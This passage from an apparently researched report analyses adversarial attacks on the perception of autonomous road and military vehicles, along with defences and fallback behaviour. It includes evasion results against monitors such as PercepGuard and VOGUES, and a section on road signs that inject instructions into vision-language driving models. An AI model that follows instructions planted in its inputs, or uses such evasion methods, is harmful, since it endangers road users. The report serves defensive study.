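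RAND's study includes a rare direct comparison between an adversarial attack and cruder methods, though it used speech recordings. Software that identifies speakers by their voices was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings. An adversarial attack lowered this to 70%, but adding static lowered it to 56%, and reducing their sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the adversarial attack had been designed to fool software that transcribes speech. Still, an attacker shouldn't assume the more sophisticated method works better.

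Development costs are a further disadvantage. An adversarial input may require a captured vehicle, a laboratory and many trials before the first attempt. If development costs *D*, an army can make *n* attempts before the enemy changes the software, each attempt costs another *c*, and each succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is:

$$C = \frac{D/n + c}{p}$$

Suppose an attack costs $200,000 to develop and $50 per attempt, and one attempt in five succeeds. If the army gets 100 attempts, each success costs about $10,000. If it gets 10,000 attempts, each success costs $350.

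An attack drone has almost no development cost for the unit that uses it. The Decoder, citing a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that automatic guidance over the last part of the flight raised the hit rate of small drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. At an illustrative price of $500 per drone, each hit would cost about $3,300 at a 15% hit rate and about $670 at 75%, so better guidance makes drones harder to compete with on cost. The example shows that adversarial inputs become competitive when many vehicles run the same software for a long time.

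Ukraine's ground robots are not yet such a target. The Decoder names seven models in use, and people drive nearly all of them. Ryan reports that President Zelenskyy ordered the supply of 50,000 ground robots, but an attacker could spread an attack's development costs over them only if many used the same self-driving software.

An attack drone usually damages the vehicle, while a false obstacle can leave it intact for capture, along with its cargo, software and any cryptographic keys. Deniability matters little at the front, where both sides fire openly, but it could matter more in a city behind the lines. An agent who shoots at a robotaxi there risks arrest, while one who leaves a patterned board by the road may not attract attention.

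### Do adversarial inputs matter in war?

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. These attacks require a lot of knowledge, often depend on conditions the attacker cannot control, and may stop working once the enemy discovers them. Simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective. In one of the team's simulations, small metal reflectors on vehicles lowered a radar-image detector's score from 57% to 32%, and retraining the detector raised it back to 56%.

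The record in Ukraine supports the sceptics. Both armies have strong reasons to stop the other's supply vehicles, but accounts of how these vehicles are stopped describe explosives, lost signals and bad ground. An enemy who can already destroy a robot with a drone gains little from confusing its software first, and a robot driven by a person may have no such software.

David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in IEEE Spectrum that adversarial inputs are more likely in war than in everyday life. He reasons that they are unlikely to turn up by chance because they take careful work to make, but that an enemy in war has the time, energy and ability to do it. Armies also want to send robots into the most dangerous places, which are dangerous largely because the enemy controls them.

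The shift towards self-driving strengthens his case. Jamming is the obvious way to stop a robot that needs a radio link. A vehicle that drives itself through a jammed area depends on its own perception instead, so deceiving its sensors becomes more valuable. The Lava regiment wants autonomy partly to get around jamming. The striped trucks suggest that soldiers will try to confuse machine vision when they think it threatens them, even without a laboratory or proof that the method works.

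Danks recommends keeping people involved, since the inputs that fool software rarely fool a person. People already control today's remotely driven robots, and the sceptics have the stronger argument there. Their argument is weaker for civilian robotaxis in a city under attack, because these share software across a fleet, stop when they are unsure, and operate where an attacker may need to stay unnoticed. RAND's researchers reviewed the Uber crash in Tempe but did not test attacks on self-driving cars. The law of armed conflict limits attacks on civilians, but not every attacker will obey it.

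The lack of a confirmed attack on a ground vehicle's perception is only modest evidence that none has happened. Armies have reasons to keep both successful attacks and their own weaknesses secret. A robot that stops for a false obstacle and is then hit by a drone also leaves much the same wreck as one hit while stuck in mud. Unless its sensor recordings survive, its owners may never learn why it stopped.

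## Which defences stop adversarial inputs, and at what cost?

Software defences can make adversarial inputs less likely to succeed, but no known defence stops all of them. The defences with the strongest guarantees cover only small patches and slow the software down. Checks on how objects move detect most attacks by people who don't know about the checks, but some attacks designed to get around them succeed. Every defence also worsens performance when there is no attack, usually by reducing accuracy, slowing the software or causing false alarms.

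Researchers often study defences but test them less thoroughly. Of the 237 papers that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed, 115 mainly concern defences. Curran and colleagues complain that papers about attacks often add a defence as an afterthought and that few defences come with a proof of security.

### Training on attacks and filtering images

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the right answer on attacked inputs. In the notation used earlier, it chooses parameters *θ* that keep the loss *J* small even under the worst change *δ* in the permitted set *S*:

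$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\delta \in S} \; J(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; y)$$

Finding the worst change to an image usually takes several steps, each needing about as much computing as an ordinary training step. With ten such steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as long.

Adversarial training protects only against the kinds of change in *S*. A model trained on printed patches may still fail when a flickering light puts stripes across the image. Zhou and colleagues warn that adversarially trained models can fail against new attack methods. Curran and colleagues consider the technique much stronger against known attacks, but with slightly worse performance in normal conditions.

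Adversarial training can bring only a small improvement, even against a known attack. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested it on a model that predicts where other road users will go. One measure of the attack's success fell from 40% to 35%. Without an attack, the average error in predicted final positions rose from 2.18 to 2.22 metres. The extra training was short, so longer training might work better.

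Input filtering changes each image before the model processes it, for example by compressing or smoothing it. This can erase the fine differences between pixels that many digital attacks depend on, and it adds little delay. But an attacker who knows about the filter can look for a pattern that survives it. Filtering is probably less effective against a printed patch, which already has to work despite distance and blur. A strong filter may also remove the few pixels that show a distant pedestrian.

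Curran and colleagues mention two physical filters, camera hoods and light-scattering films, that can block a direct laser beam. Both reduce the area an attacker can target, but neither affects a pattern printed on an object.

### A guarantee against small patches

Filters and adversarial training have no guarantee, so a better attack may defeat them. A certified defence has a mathematical proof that, for some images, no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents one for image classifiers. It assumes that the attacker adds a single square patch of limited size, which may contain any pattern and appear anywhere in the image. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the defence.

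PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, and compares the classifier's answers. Its standard version uses 36 mask positions, spaced so that at least one mask completely covers any patch of the assumed size. It then works as follows:

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the 36 resulting images. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each minority answer and keep the mask that produced it in place. Add a second mask at each of the 36 positions and classify the images again.
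3. If all 36 new answers match the minority answer, return it. Otherwise, discard it and try the next one.
4. If no minority answer passes, return the majority answer.

Suppose a patch makes a stop sign look like a speed-limit sign, and the classifier labels 34 of the 36 masked images "speed limit". The other two masks cover the patch, so it labels those images "stop". PatchCleanser then adds a second mask to one of these two images. The patch is already covered, and the label stays "stop" wherever the second mask goes. PatchCleanser therefore returns "stop", even though most of the first labels were wrong.

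A wrong minority answer fails the same test. If the first mask does not cover the patch, one of the second masks will cover it and restore the correct answer, which breaks the agreement.

The proof requires the classifier *F* to give the correct answer *y* on the unattacked image *x* with any two masks applied:

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for every pair of masks } m_0, m_1$$

This is a demanding condition because the masks have to be larger than the patch. For an image *n* pixels wide, a patch *p* pixels wide and *k* mask positions along each side, the spacing *s* and the mask width *m* are:

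$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1$$

The brackets mean rounding up. In an image 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of the area. With six mask positions along each side, the spacing is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide, so it covers four times the patch's area. Using fewer positions saves time but requires larger masks, which hide more of the object.

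Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The defence lowered the best model's accuracy on unattacked images only from 84.8% to 83.9%. It guaranteed the correct answer on 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Another 21.8% were classified correctly when unattacked but had no guarantee, though a real attack might still fail on many of them.

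| Attacker's patch | Images with a guaranteed correct answer |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square, about 8% | 46.1% |
| One square, 25% | 20.5% |
| Two squares, 1% each (500 images) | 45.8% |

The guarantee covered a larger share of images when the classifier had fewer categories to distinguish. On a ten-category subset of ImageNet, it held for 96.4% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image. A road-sign classifier with a few dozen categories might come closer to this result than to the result for 1,000 categories.

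Speed is the main obstacle. The version with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 9 metres. A faster setting took 79 milliseconds but lowered the share of images covered by the guarantee to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masked images in parallel or checking only some frames. Newer processors would help, but the 36-mask version would still run at least 36 classifications per image, compared with one for an undefended model.

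The vehicle's distance from a patch also matters, because the patch's area in the image quadruples each time that distance halves. A patch that fills 2% of the image at 20 metres fills 8% at 10 metres. If engineers set the masks for 2%, the guarantee no longer holds at 10 metres. Classifiers that work on a cropped picture of the sign have a similar problem, because the patch takes up more of the crop than of the whole camera image.

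The certified percentage is measured on test images with known answers, so a vehicle on the road cannot use it to determine whether its current answer is among the guaranteed ones. The guarantee also does not cover LiDAR, objects with deceptive shapes, or light that affects the whole image.

Within those limits, the proof would hold even if an enemy captured the vehicle and extracted its software, which makes certified defences attractive in war. *PatchCURE* (2023) aims to reduce the accuracy they lose and the computing they need. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends them to images with several labels, which are closer to street scenes, but a vehicle must also locate each object.

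### Does an object move like what it appears to be?

A defence can check the perception stack's output instead of cleaning up its input. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues developed PercepGuard to detect attacks that change an object's label. A car mislabelled as a pedestrian still tends to move like a car, so PercepGuard looks for a mismatch between an object's label and its motion.

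The detector and tracker give each object a label and a series of boxes marking its position and size in successive frames. PercepGuard feeds only the boxes to a small neural network, which updates its memory with each frame and predicts what kind of object would move that way. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

Five frames are enough for a decision, which the researchers equate to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But the recorded drives they used had only five frames a second, so five frames covered nearly a second of movement. A faster camera might need more frames to capture as much movement.

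PercepGuard raised false alarms for about 5% of objects in unattacked recordings. The table shows how many successful label changes it detected in recorded and simulated drives.

| Attacker and version of PercepGuard | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of PercepGuard | 99.6–100% |
| Adaptive attacker, smallest patch | 98.7% |
| Adaptive attacker, largest patch | 85.7% |
| Adaptive attacker who can alter over half of the image | 42.4% |
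| Adaptive attacker, largest patch, PercepGuard also uses speed data (simulated) | 99.4% |
| As above, but the attacker also falsifies the vehicle's own speed | 85.3% |
| As above, but the attacker also falsifies LiDAR | 72.7% |

Speed data helps because an attacker can change the shape of an object's bounding box more easily than its movement. If the vehicle travels at 50 km/h and the object ahead stays at the same distance, the object is also travelling at about 50 km/h and cannot be a pedestrian. To hide this, the attacker would also have to falsify the vehicle's own speed reading. Man and colleagues say that known attacks on speed sensors require the attacker to be within a few centimetres of the vehicle.

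The researchers also drove one vehicle behind another that carried a screen, and used a projector in some runs. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. It missed the other two when both vehicles were moving at about 2 mph, which is also a plausible speed for a pedestrian. These misses matter for uncrewed ground vehicles because the robot that rescued a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk was even slower on average.

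PercepGuard did less well in another group's test. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a competing defence, ran PercepGuard on 147 attacked sequences in which cars appeared as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score was 0.781 out of 1, and the competing defence scored between 0.812 and 0.834. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

PercepGuard also has a more basic limit, because it only compares an object's label with its movement. A hiding attack may leave no bounding boxes to check, and an attack that shifts an object's box slightly without changing its label may not look suspicious. In the trajectory-prediction study, PercepGuard detected only 4 of 400 box-shifting attacks.

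### Comparing frames, cameras and sensors

Simpler checks use fixed rules that an engineer can read. *PerceMon* (2021) gives the example that an object's bounding box must overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30%. An attack that makes the box jump suddenly would break this rule. However, *PerceMon* also notes that detectors frequently lose objects from one frame to the next in ordinary use, so a strict rule will often raise false alarms.

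*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a similar check for LiDAR, which looks for false cars by comparing data over time. The paper reports a detection success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%, at 41 checks a second. Other defences look for LiDAR shadows, the empty areas behind solid objects where the laser cannot reach. If an attacker removes an object's points, its shadow may remain. Curran and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker could fill the shadow with false points.

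End-to-end driving models may have no list of objects to check, so a monitor has to work with the images themselves. *AD$^2$* (2026) proposes one for models such as Transfuser and Interfuser, which use three cameras with overlapping views. A trained classifier looks for differences between the cameras where their views overlap, and for unnatural changes between successive frames. This suits interference that affects each camera differently. A real object with a deceptive pattern would be harder to detect because it looks much the same in overlapping views. The classifier may also work less well against attacks unlike those in its training data.

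A check that compares different kinds of sensor should be harder to evade, unless one cause affects them all, as with the specially shaped objects described in the section on fusion. Khan and colleagues found no defences that considered consistency between sensors in the attack studies they reviewed. Zhou and colleagues recommend the measure of disagreement described earlier and a way to keep driving on the better sensor when one fails badly, but they built neither. The lane check described in the section on satellite positioning is a rare example of a comparison between sensors that researchers have tested on a moving vehicle.

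### When the attacker knows the defence

A high detection rate against ordinary attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who has studied it. Ordinary attacks are designed only to make the model err, so testing the defence against such an attacker requires adaptive attacks, which are designed to make the model err without triggering an alarm.

*FlyTrap* (2025) tested an attack on drones that follow a person. The attacker's pattern makes the tracking software misjudge the person's size, so the drone comes too close. The researchers ran the attack against two defences, PercepGuard and VOGUES, first without accounting for them and then with a version adapted to evade them.

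*VOGUES* describes a defence that checks whether an object's parts, such as a person's limbs, are present and move naturally. It reports that the defence detected 96.8% of attacks, with false alarms in 3.3% of cases. Adaptive attacks needed disturbances 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on tracking.

| Defence in the drone test | Ordinary attack detected | Adaptive attack detected | False alarms on normal tracking |
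|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 60.7% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| VOGUES | 88.8% | 52.4% | 3.7% |

Avoiding the alarms generally weakened the attack only slightly. A third defence, VisionGuard, compares a drone's movement with a forecast. It failed to detect the attack at any alarm threshold in simulation.

These results do not carry over directly to road vehicles. The drones followed one person, whereas a car tracks many objects. The test of PercepGuard used only bounding boxes, without the speed data that had helped so much against adaptive attacks. *FlyTrap* also rebuilt part of VOGUES because the developers had not released that part. Still, PercepGuard detected 85.7% of adaptive attacks with the largest patch in its developers' test and 2.8% in *FlyTrap*'s, so passing a single adaptive test is weak evidence that a defence is secure.

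Many defences have not had an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the defence and tries to get around it. The 2021 LiDAR check left attacks lasting several consecutive frames to future work, although an attacker trying to make a vehicle brake would normally keep a false obstacle in place for more than one frame. PatchCleanser does not need an adaptive test for the patches it covers, because its guarantee already allows for the worst possible pattern.

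Man and colleagues estimate that a display large enough to evade the basic version of PercepGuard might cost about $40,000. Defenders sometimes argue that evasion costs too much, but that price would deter a vandal more than an army trying to capture a loaded supply vehicle.

### How many false alarms can a vehicle tolerate?

Small error rates per frame add up for alarms just as they do for needless stops. If a monitor checks *r* frames a second and wrongly raises an alarm on a share *q* of them, the number of false alarms per hour is:

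$$A = 3600 \, r \, q$$

If *q* is 0.1% and the camera records ten frames a second, this gives 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. A vehicle that stopped each time would be useless. If one operator supervised ten such vehicles, an alarm would arrive every ten seconds, and the operator would probably start to ignore them.

PercepGuard's 5% false-alarm rate is per object, not per frame, so the number of false alarms depends on traffic. The recordings in the study contained about 130,000 objects in nearly 18 hours of driving, or roughly 7,300 an hour. If the 5% rate applied to all of them, PercepGuard would raise about 365 false alarms an hour. A vehicle could avoid most of these by checking only objects near its path, but if it checked one object in 50, there would still be about seven false alarms an hour.

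An alarm's usefulness also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary objects. If one object in 10,000 is an attack, it would raise about 500 false alarms for each real one. If one object in 100 is an attack, as might happen on a heavily contested road, about one alarm in six would be real, so the monitor could be useful near the front even if it is a nuisance in peacetime.

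Requiring two alarms in a row sharply reduces the number of false alarms if errors in successive frames are independent. In the frame example, the rate would fall from 36 an hour to about one every 28 hours. Real errors tend to persist from frame to frame, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting for a second alarm also gives the attacker more time.

An enemy can exploit false alarms too. In the *FlyTrap* tests, an umbrella with no adversarial pattern triggered the VOGUES defence 66.3% of the time, more often than the adaptive attack did. If an alarm makes a vehicle stop, an attacker may need only an unusual object to stop it.

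Xiang and colleagues make a related criticism of Minority Reports, an earlier patch defence that detects an attack but does not recover the correct answer. An attacker can make it refuse to answer every time, which is a serious problem for a vehicle with no human driver. In one comparison, it guaranteed detection on up to 74.3% of images. PatchCleanser guaranteed correct answers on a smaller share, but that is a stronger guarantee than detection.

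### Limiting what a sign can command

None of these defences directly addresses signs that give instructions to a vision-language model. The text often has nothing wrong with it as an image, and the sign moves as a real sign would. The error occurs when the text influences a decision that should depend on something else. The limits below are inferences from how the attack works, not tested defences.

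One option is to let text make the vehicle more cautious but never less cautious. A sign could make it slow down or stop, but could not make it ignore an obstacle that another sensor has detected. In the photograph tests by Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the command to proceed towards a vehicle in about 90% of cases when a sign was present. Suppose a separate obstacle detector that does not process text could block that command, but missed the vehicle 2% of the time. If the errors were independent, the dangerous command would get through in about 1.8% of cases.

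This would not stop an attacker who wants to halt the vehicle or send it down another road. Software could require confirmation from an operator or a digitally signed message before changing route. A vehicle might stop at a handwritten warning of mines while it waits for confirmation. That is safer than ignoring the warning, but it leaves the vehicle stationary, possibly for a long time if the enemy is also jamming the link.

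A stricter design would send signs to a separate reader that recognises only a fixed list of meanings, such as a speed limit or a closed road, and would cover other text before passing the image to the driving model. The vehicle would lose useful information from improvised signs, and the sign reader would still be vulnerable to adversarial patches.

### Retraining during a war

When a defence fails, engineers can add examples of the attack to the training data and update the model. Curran and colleagues write that self-driving companies already use a find-and-fix approach to unfamiliar crashes. In peacetime, the cause of a crash does not change in response to the repair, whereas an enemy who notices that an attack has stopped working will look for another.

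The table gives an illustrative timetable for one cycle. The times are assumptions, not measurements.

| Stage | Time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting the attack | 7 days | The wreck may look like any other loss |
| Collecting examples | 3 days | Recordings may be few, or destroyed with the vehicle |
| Retraining | 1 day | The model may get worse at other tasks |
| Testing | 4 days | Old attacks and ordinary driving need testing too |
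| Updating vehicles | 5 days | Jamming may block downloads in the field |

The repair cycle takes 20 days. If the enemy introduces a new attack every 30 days, the vehicles are exposed two thirds of the time. If the enemy needs only 15 days, each repair arrives after the enemy has replaced the attack it was meant to stop.

Skipping the tests would reduce exposure from 20 days to 16. Detecting the attack in one day instead of seven would reduce it to 14, without putting untested software on the road. Having vehicles save their sensor data after an unexplained stop, and transmit a short sample when they can, may therefore reduce exposure more than a faster update process would.

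Engineers can quickly add a captured pattern digitally to thousands of recorded scenes, but the results may not match how a camera records the pattern in rain or dust. An enemy who expects engineers to collect examples could also leave misleading objects for them to find, hoping to poison the next model. Someone therefore needs to check the labels and record where each example came from.

Retraining can fix one problem and create another, hence the warning that drones trained to spot striped trucks might flag civilian vehicles. Engineers should therefore test each new model on ordinary journeys and against both the new attack and every earlier one. They can run much of this testing in parallel on recorded drives, but they still need closed-loop tests.

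An untested update can do more damage than the attack, because it reaches every vehicle that installs it. Suppose an army loses two vehicles a day to an attack. Skipping four days of tests would save about eight vehicles. If a bad update could disable 100 vehicles, skipping the tests would be worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault were below 8%. With a less damaging attack or a larger fleet, the acceptable chance would be lower.

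Updating a few vehicles first limits the harm if the new version fails, provided they can return to the previous one. They should drive varied routes, because an update that works on dry roads may fail in mud. In the meantime, commanders can warn operators about the attack, avoid the affected road or lower the vehicles' speed. These measures can take effect within hours and do not require a new model.

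## How can a vehicle be made, and shown to be, safe enough for a hostile setting?

No defence stops every attack and repairs take time, so a vehicle also needs a safe way to behave when its sensors are unreliable. Its makers need evidence that this behaviour works, and someone has to decide whether that evidence justifies using the vehicle to carry people or supplies.

A self-driving vehicle's usual fallback is to stop and ask for help. Two incidents involving American robotaxis show how this can go wrong even without an enemy. The standards for such vehicles treat faults, poor performance and hacking separately, and together they only partly cover deliberate deception of sensors.

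### What should a vehicle do when it distrusts its sensors?

The usual minimal-risk condition is a stop, because a stationary vehicle cannot run into anything. This assumes that the vehicle stops somewhere safe and that help will come, which may not be true for a shuttle on a single-lane evacuation route or a convoy under observation.

The table compares the main responses, assuming that an enemy may also jam the vehicle's communications. The comparisons are inferences from how each response works.

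| Response | With communications jammed | Best suited to | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Still works, but nobody may know that the vehicle needs help | A vehicle with no usable view of the road | It blocks the road or becomes a target |
| Slow down | Still works | Doubt about one sensor while the others agree | More time in a dangerous place |
| Retreat | Works over short distances | Trouble ahead and a clear road behind | It hits something behind it or drifts off its path |
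| Remote driving | Fails | A working link and an operator who is free | The enemy can cut the link when the vehicle needs it |
| Hand over to a person aboard | Still works | A trained person with controls and a clear view | The person is distracted or takes over too late |

A vehicle needs much less distance to stop when it drives slowly. At 40 km/h, a vehicle that takes a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 27 metres to stop. At 10 km/h, it needs less than 4 metres. The long-range LiDAR attacks described earlier lost their full effect when the vehicle was 20 to 40 metres away, so a slow vehicle could still stop in time. But it would take 12 minutes to cover 2 kilometres, compared with 3 minutes at the higher speed.

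The vehicle can retreat along the path it has just driven, for which it has better information than for the road ahead. If it relies on its wheel sensors, the one-degree heading error considered earlier would put it about 0.9 metres to one side after 50 metres and 3.5 metres after 200. It therefore needs another way to follow the road on a longer retreat. In a convoy, the vehicles behind also have to move first, which is difficult to arrange without radio.

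Remote driving needs a continuous video link, but an operator can sometimes help with much less. The vehicle could send one compressed picture, and the operator could send back a short signed instruction to pass an obstacle on the left or right. These messages may get through when video cannot. The vehicle still needs a plan for when no reply arrives.

Handing over to a person does not depend on a link, but the Uber crash in Tempe shows the risk of relying on someone who has had nothing to do for most of the journey. It would be better for the vehicle to slow to walking pace first, so the person has time to look around before taking over. Most uncrewed ground vehicles have no one to hand over to, unless soldiers nearby can reach the controls.

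The choice between stopping and moving on depends heavily on the place. Suppose a stationary vehicle has a chance *h* of being hit in each minute. Over *t* minutes, its chance of being hit is:

$$P = 1 - (1-h)^{t}$$

If *h* is 0.5% and help takes 40 minutes, *P* is about 18%. If the vehicle instead drives 500 metres to shelter at 10 km/h, it is exposed for three minutes, and *P* is 1.5%. Moving is then better unless the chance of an equally serious crash on the way is above roughly 17%. On a quiet street where *h* is 0.001%, the risk of waiting is only 0.04%, so the vehicle should stop.

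A vehicle under attack is unlikely to estimate *h* well. Planners can instead mark in advance whether the vehicle should stop on each stretch of a route or leave it, and mark refuges where it can wait without blocking the road. The planners will sometimes be wrong, but an attacker cannot change their decisions by deceiving a sensor.

A vehicle on a civilian route should never drive towards a person it has detected. An enemy can exploit this rule by standing in the road, an attack that Bates rated highly against military supply vehicles. Bates also mentions destroying a military vehicle to prevent its capture, but does not recommend it. That is not an option for a vehicle carrying passengers, so the remaining protection has to come from guards or a different route.

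### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The cars generally recognised the dark signals, so their sensors evidently worked, and the problem was how the cars responded.

Waymo (2026) explained this in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo began calling cars back at about 3 p.m. because the power cut had reached its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests began to rise well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

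According to the filing, 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers moved it by hand. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

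The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a city hearing in March 2026 instead describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That is nearly twice the number of vehicles in the filing, so the account probably counts stops as vehicles. But its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits the filing, because 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

A small number of vehicles caused the most serious harm. According to SFCTA, at least three directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. In its filing, Waymo confirms that emergency workers moved two of its vehicles, but says it cannot speculate about what the emergency services experienced.

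The reports differ on how much lost communications contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) says the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with their base and that most pulled over and parked. In its filing, Waymo blames the volume of requests and does not mention a lost link. Both problems could have occurred, but neither account gives the number of cars that lost contact.

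Waymo told the hearing that about 70 people at a time were available to assist its global fleet, CBS News reports. The fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles around the time of the outage, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), so each person covered about 36 vehicles. That ratio works if cars seldom need help and need it at different times.

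Suppose each request takes a minute, so 70 people can answer 70 a minute. If 100 arrive every minute, 300 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait more than four minutes. A power cut makes all the cars send more requests at once. An enemy could cause the same surge by attacking the electricity grid, and could jam the link to slow the answers further.

Stanford CIS notes that some waiting robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a junction could mean moving the cars in a particular order. Remote workers who handle each car separately may not see that order.

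Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company set up the confirmation requests as a precaution during early deployment and was by then giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. According to the filing, a sudden rise in requests now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out.

In a war, that regional setting would need strong protection. It makes many cars less cautious at once, so someone who switched it on falsely could affect a whole district. The setting also may not reach the cars if the mobile network has already failed. Cars could store a rule for that case, such as parking at the nearest refuge after several minutes without a connection.

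Waymo's cars again contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Independence Day celebrations in July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. The causes may have differed from those in December, but a fix for power cuts evidently did not solve the wider problem of many cars stopping in one place.

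Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More remote staff would help with a surge in requests, but they would not help a car that has lost its connection to them.

### Zoox and the smoke

In June 2026, a vehicle from Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, did not respond to smoke until after driving into it.

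*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), on the form that manufacturers submit to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives the company's own account. On 20 June an empty Zoox vehicle came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, where nobody had yet put out cones. The vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and firefighters placed cones across two of the three lanes.

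Zoox found no injuries and no other events of this kind. It decided on 7 July to issue a recall, and it strengthened its measures for keeping vehicles away from fires. On 15 July it released new software to every affected vehicle still in use on public roads. The recall covered 105 vehicles. Zoox estimated that all of them had the defect, which would be expected because they ran the same software.

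The repair took 25 days from the incident, slightly longer than the illustrative 20-day cycle in the previous section. Zoox was well placed to make a quick repair because it owned the whole fleet, got the vehicle back undamaged and faced no jamming. The recall report gives no test results for the new software, so it is better evidence that Zoox changed the software than that the change works.

The vehicle got out of the smoke with remote help, which depended on a working communications link. If the link had been jammed, the vehicle would have had to reverse by itself or wait inside the fire scene.

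A vehicle that becomes better at detecting smoke must also decide whether to enter it. In a war, the smoke may come from a burning building, a smoke grenade or a fire several streets away. Never entering smoke would let an enemy easily close a road, but always driving on could mean hitting someone the vehicle cannot detect. For a shuttle with radar, a reasonable compromise would be to enter thin smoke at walking pace and turn back from thick smoke, with the threshold set by tests.

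Other companies' robotaxis have had problems too. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA wrote to self-driving companies about several robotaxis that had driven into active emergency scenes and others that had blocked paths there.

### What do the safety standards cover?

Between them, six documents cover most of the work of assuring a self-driving road vehicle. Five are voluntary standards or specifications, though regulators and customers often expect manufacturers to follow them. The sixth, UN Regulation 155, is binding in countries that apply it. The last column of the table is about the case where someone alters a road sign so that a vision model misreads it.

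| Document | What it covers | How it treats the altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | Usually outside, because nothing has broken |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards when a system works as built but does not perform well enough, and foreseeable misuse | Covers poor sign recognition, but excludes security threats |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Security engineering, from a vehicle's design until it leaves service | Inside if the analysts treat the camera's view as a route of attack |
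| UN Regulation 155 | Approval of a manufacturer's security management and of each vehicle type | Its list of threats includes false satellite signals and tampering with a sensor's readings, but does not name altered signs |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a vehicle that drives itself | The case can include it, but the standard sets no pass mark |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The safety of a vehicle's AI components, including their training data | Covers the model's error, but is not a method for assessing attackers |

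ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a vehicle missing a sign because its camera's wiring failed. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as low sun making the software miss the sign even though the camera works.

Deliberate deception exploits a weakness in the model's performance, which safety engineers study under ISO 21448, but its cause is an attacker, whom security engineers study under ISO/SAE 21434. If an old sticker happened to make a model misread a sign, safety engineers would treat this as a performance problem, but if an enemy put the same sticker there on purpose, the case would pass to a security team that may be looking mainly at radio links and computers.

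A manufacturer can close this gap by making one team responsible for handling deception and having both groups review its work. The documents allow this but don't ensure it, because a company could satisfy each one while each group assumed that the other had dealt with altered signs.

Gao's master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, similarly argues that regulation concentrates on the vehicle and its components and neglects threats from the driving environment. Its crash figures end in January 2023, so it probably predates ISO/PAS 8800, which appeared in December 2024. That specification improves the treatment of AI errors more than that of enemy attacks.

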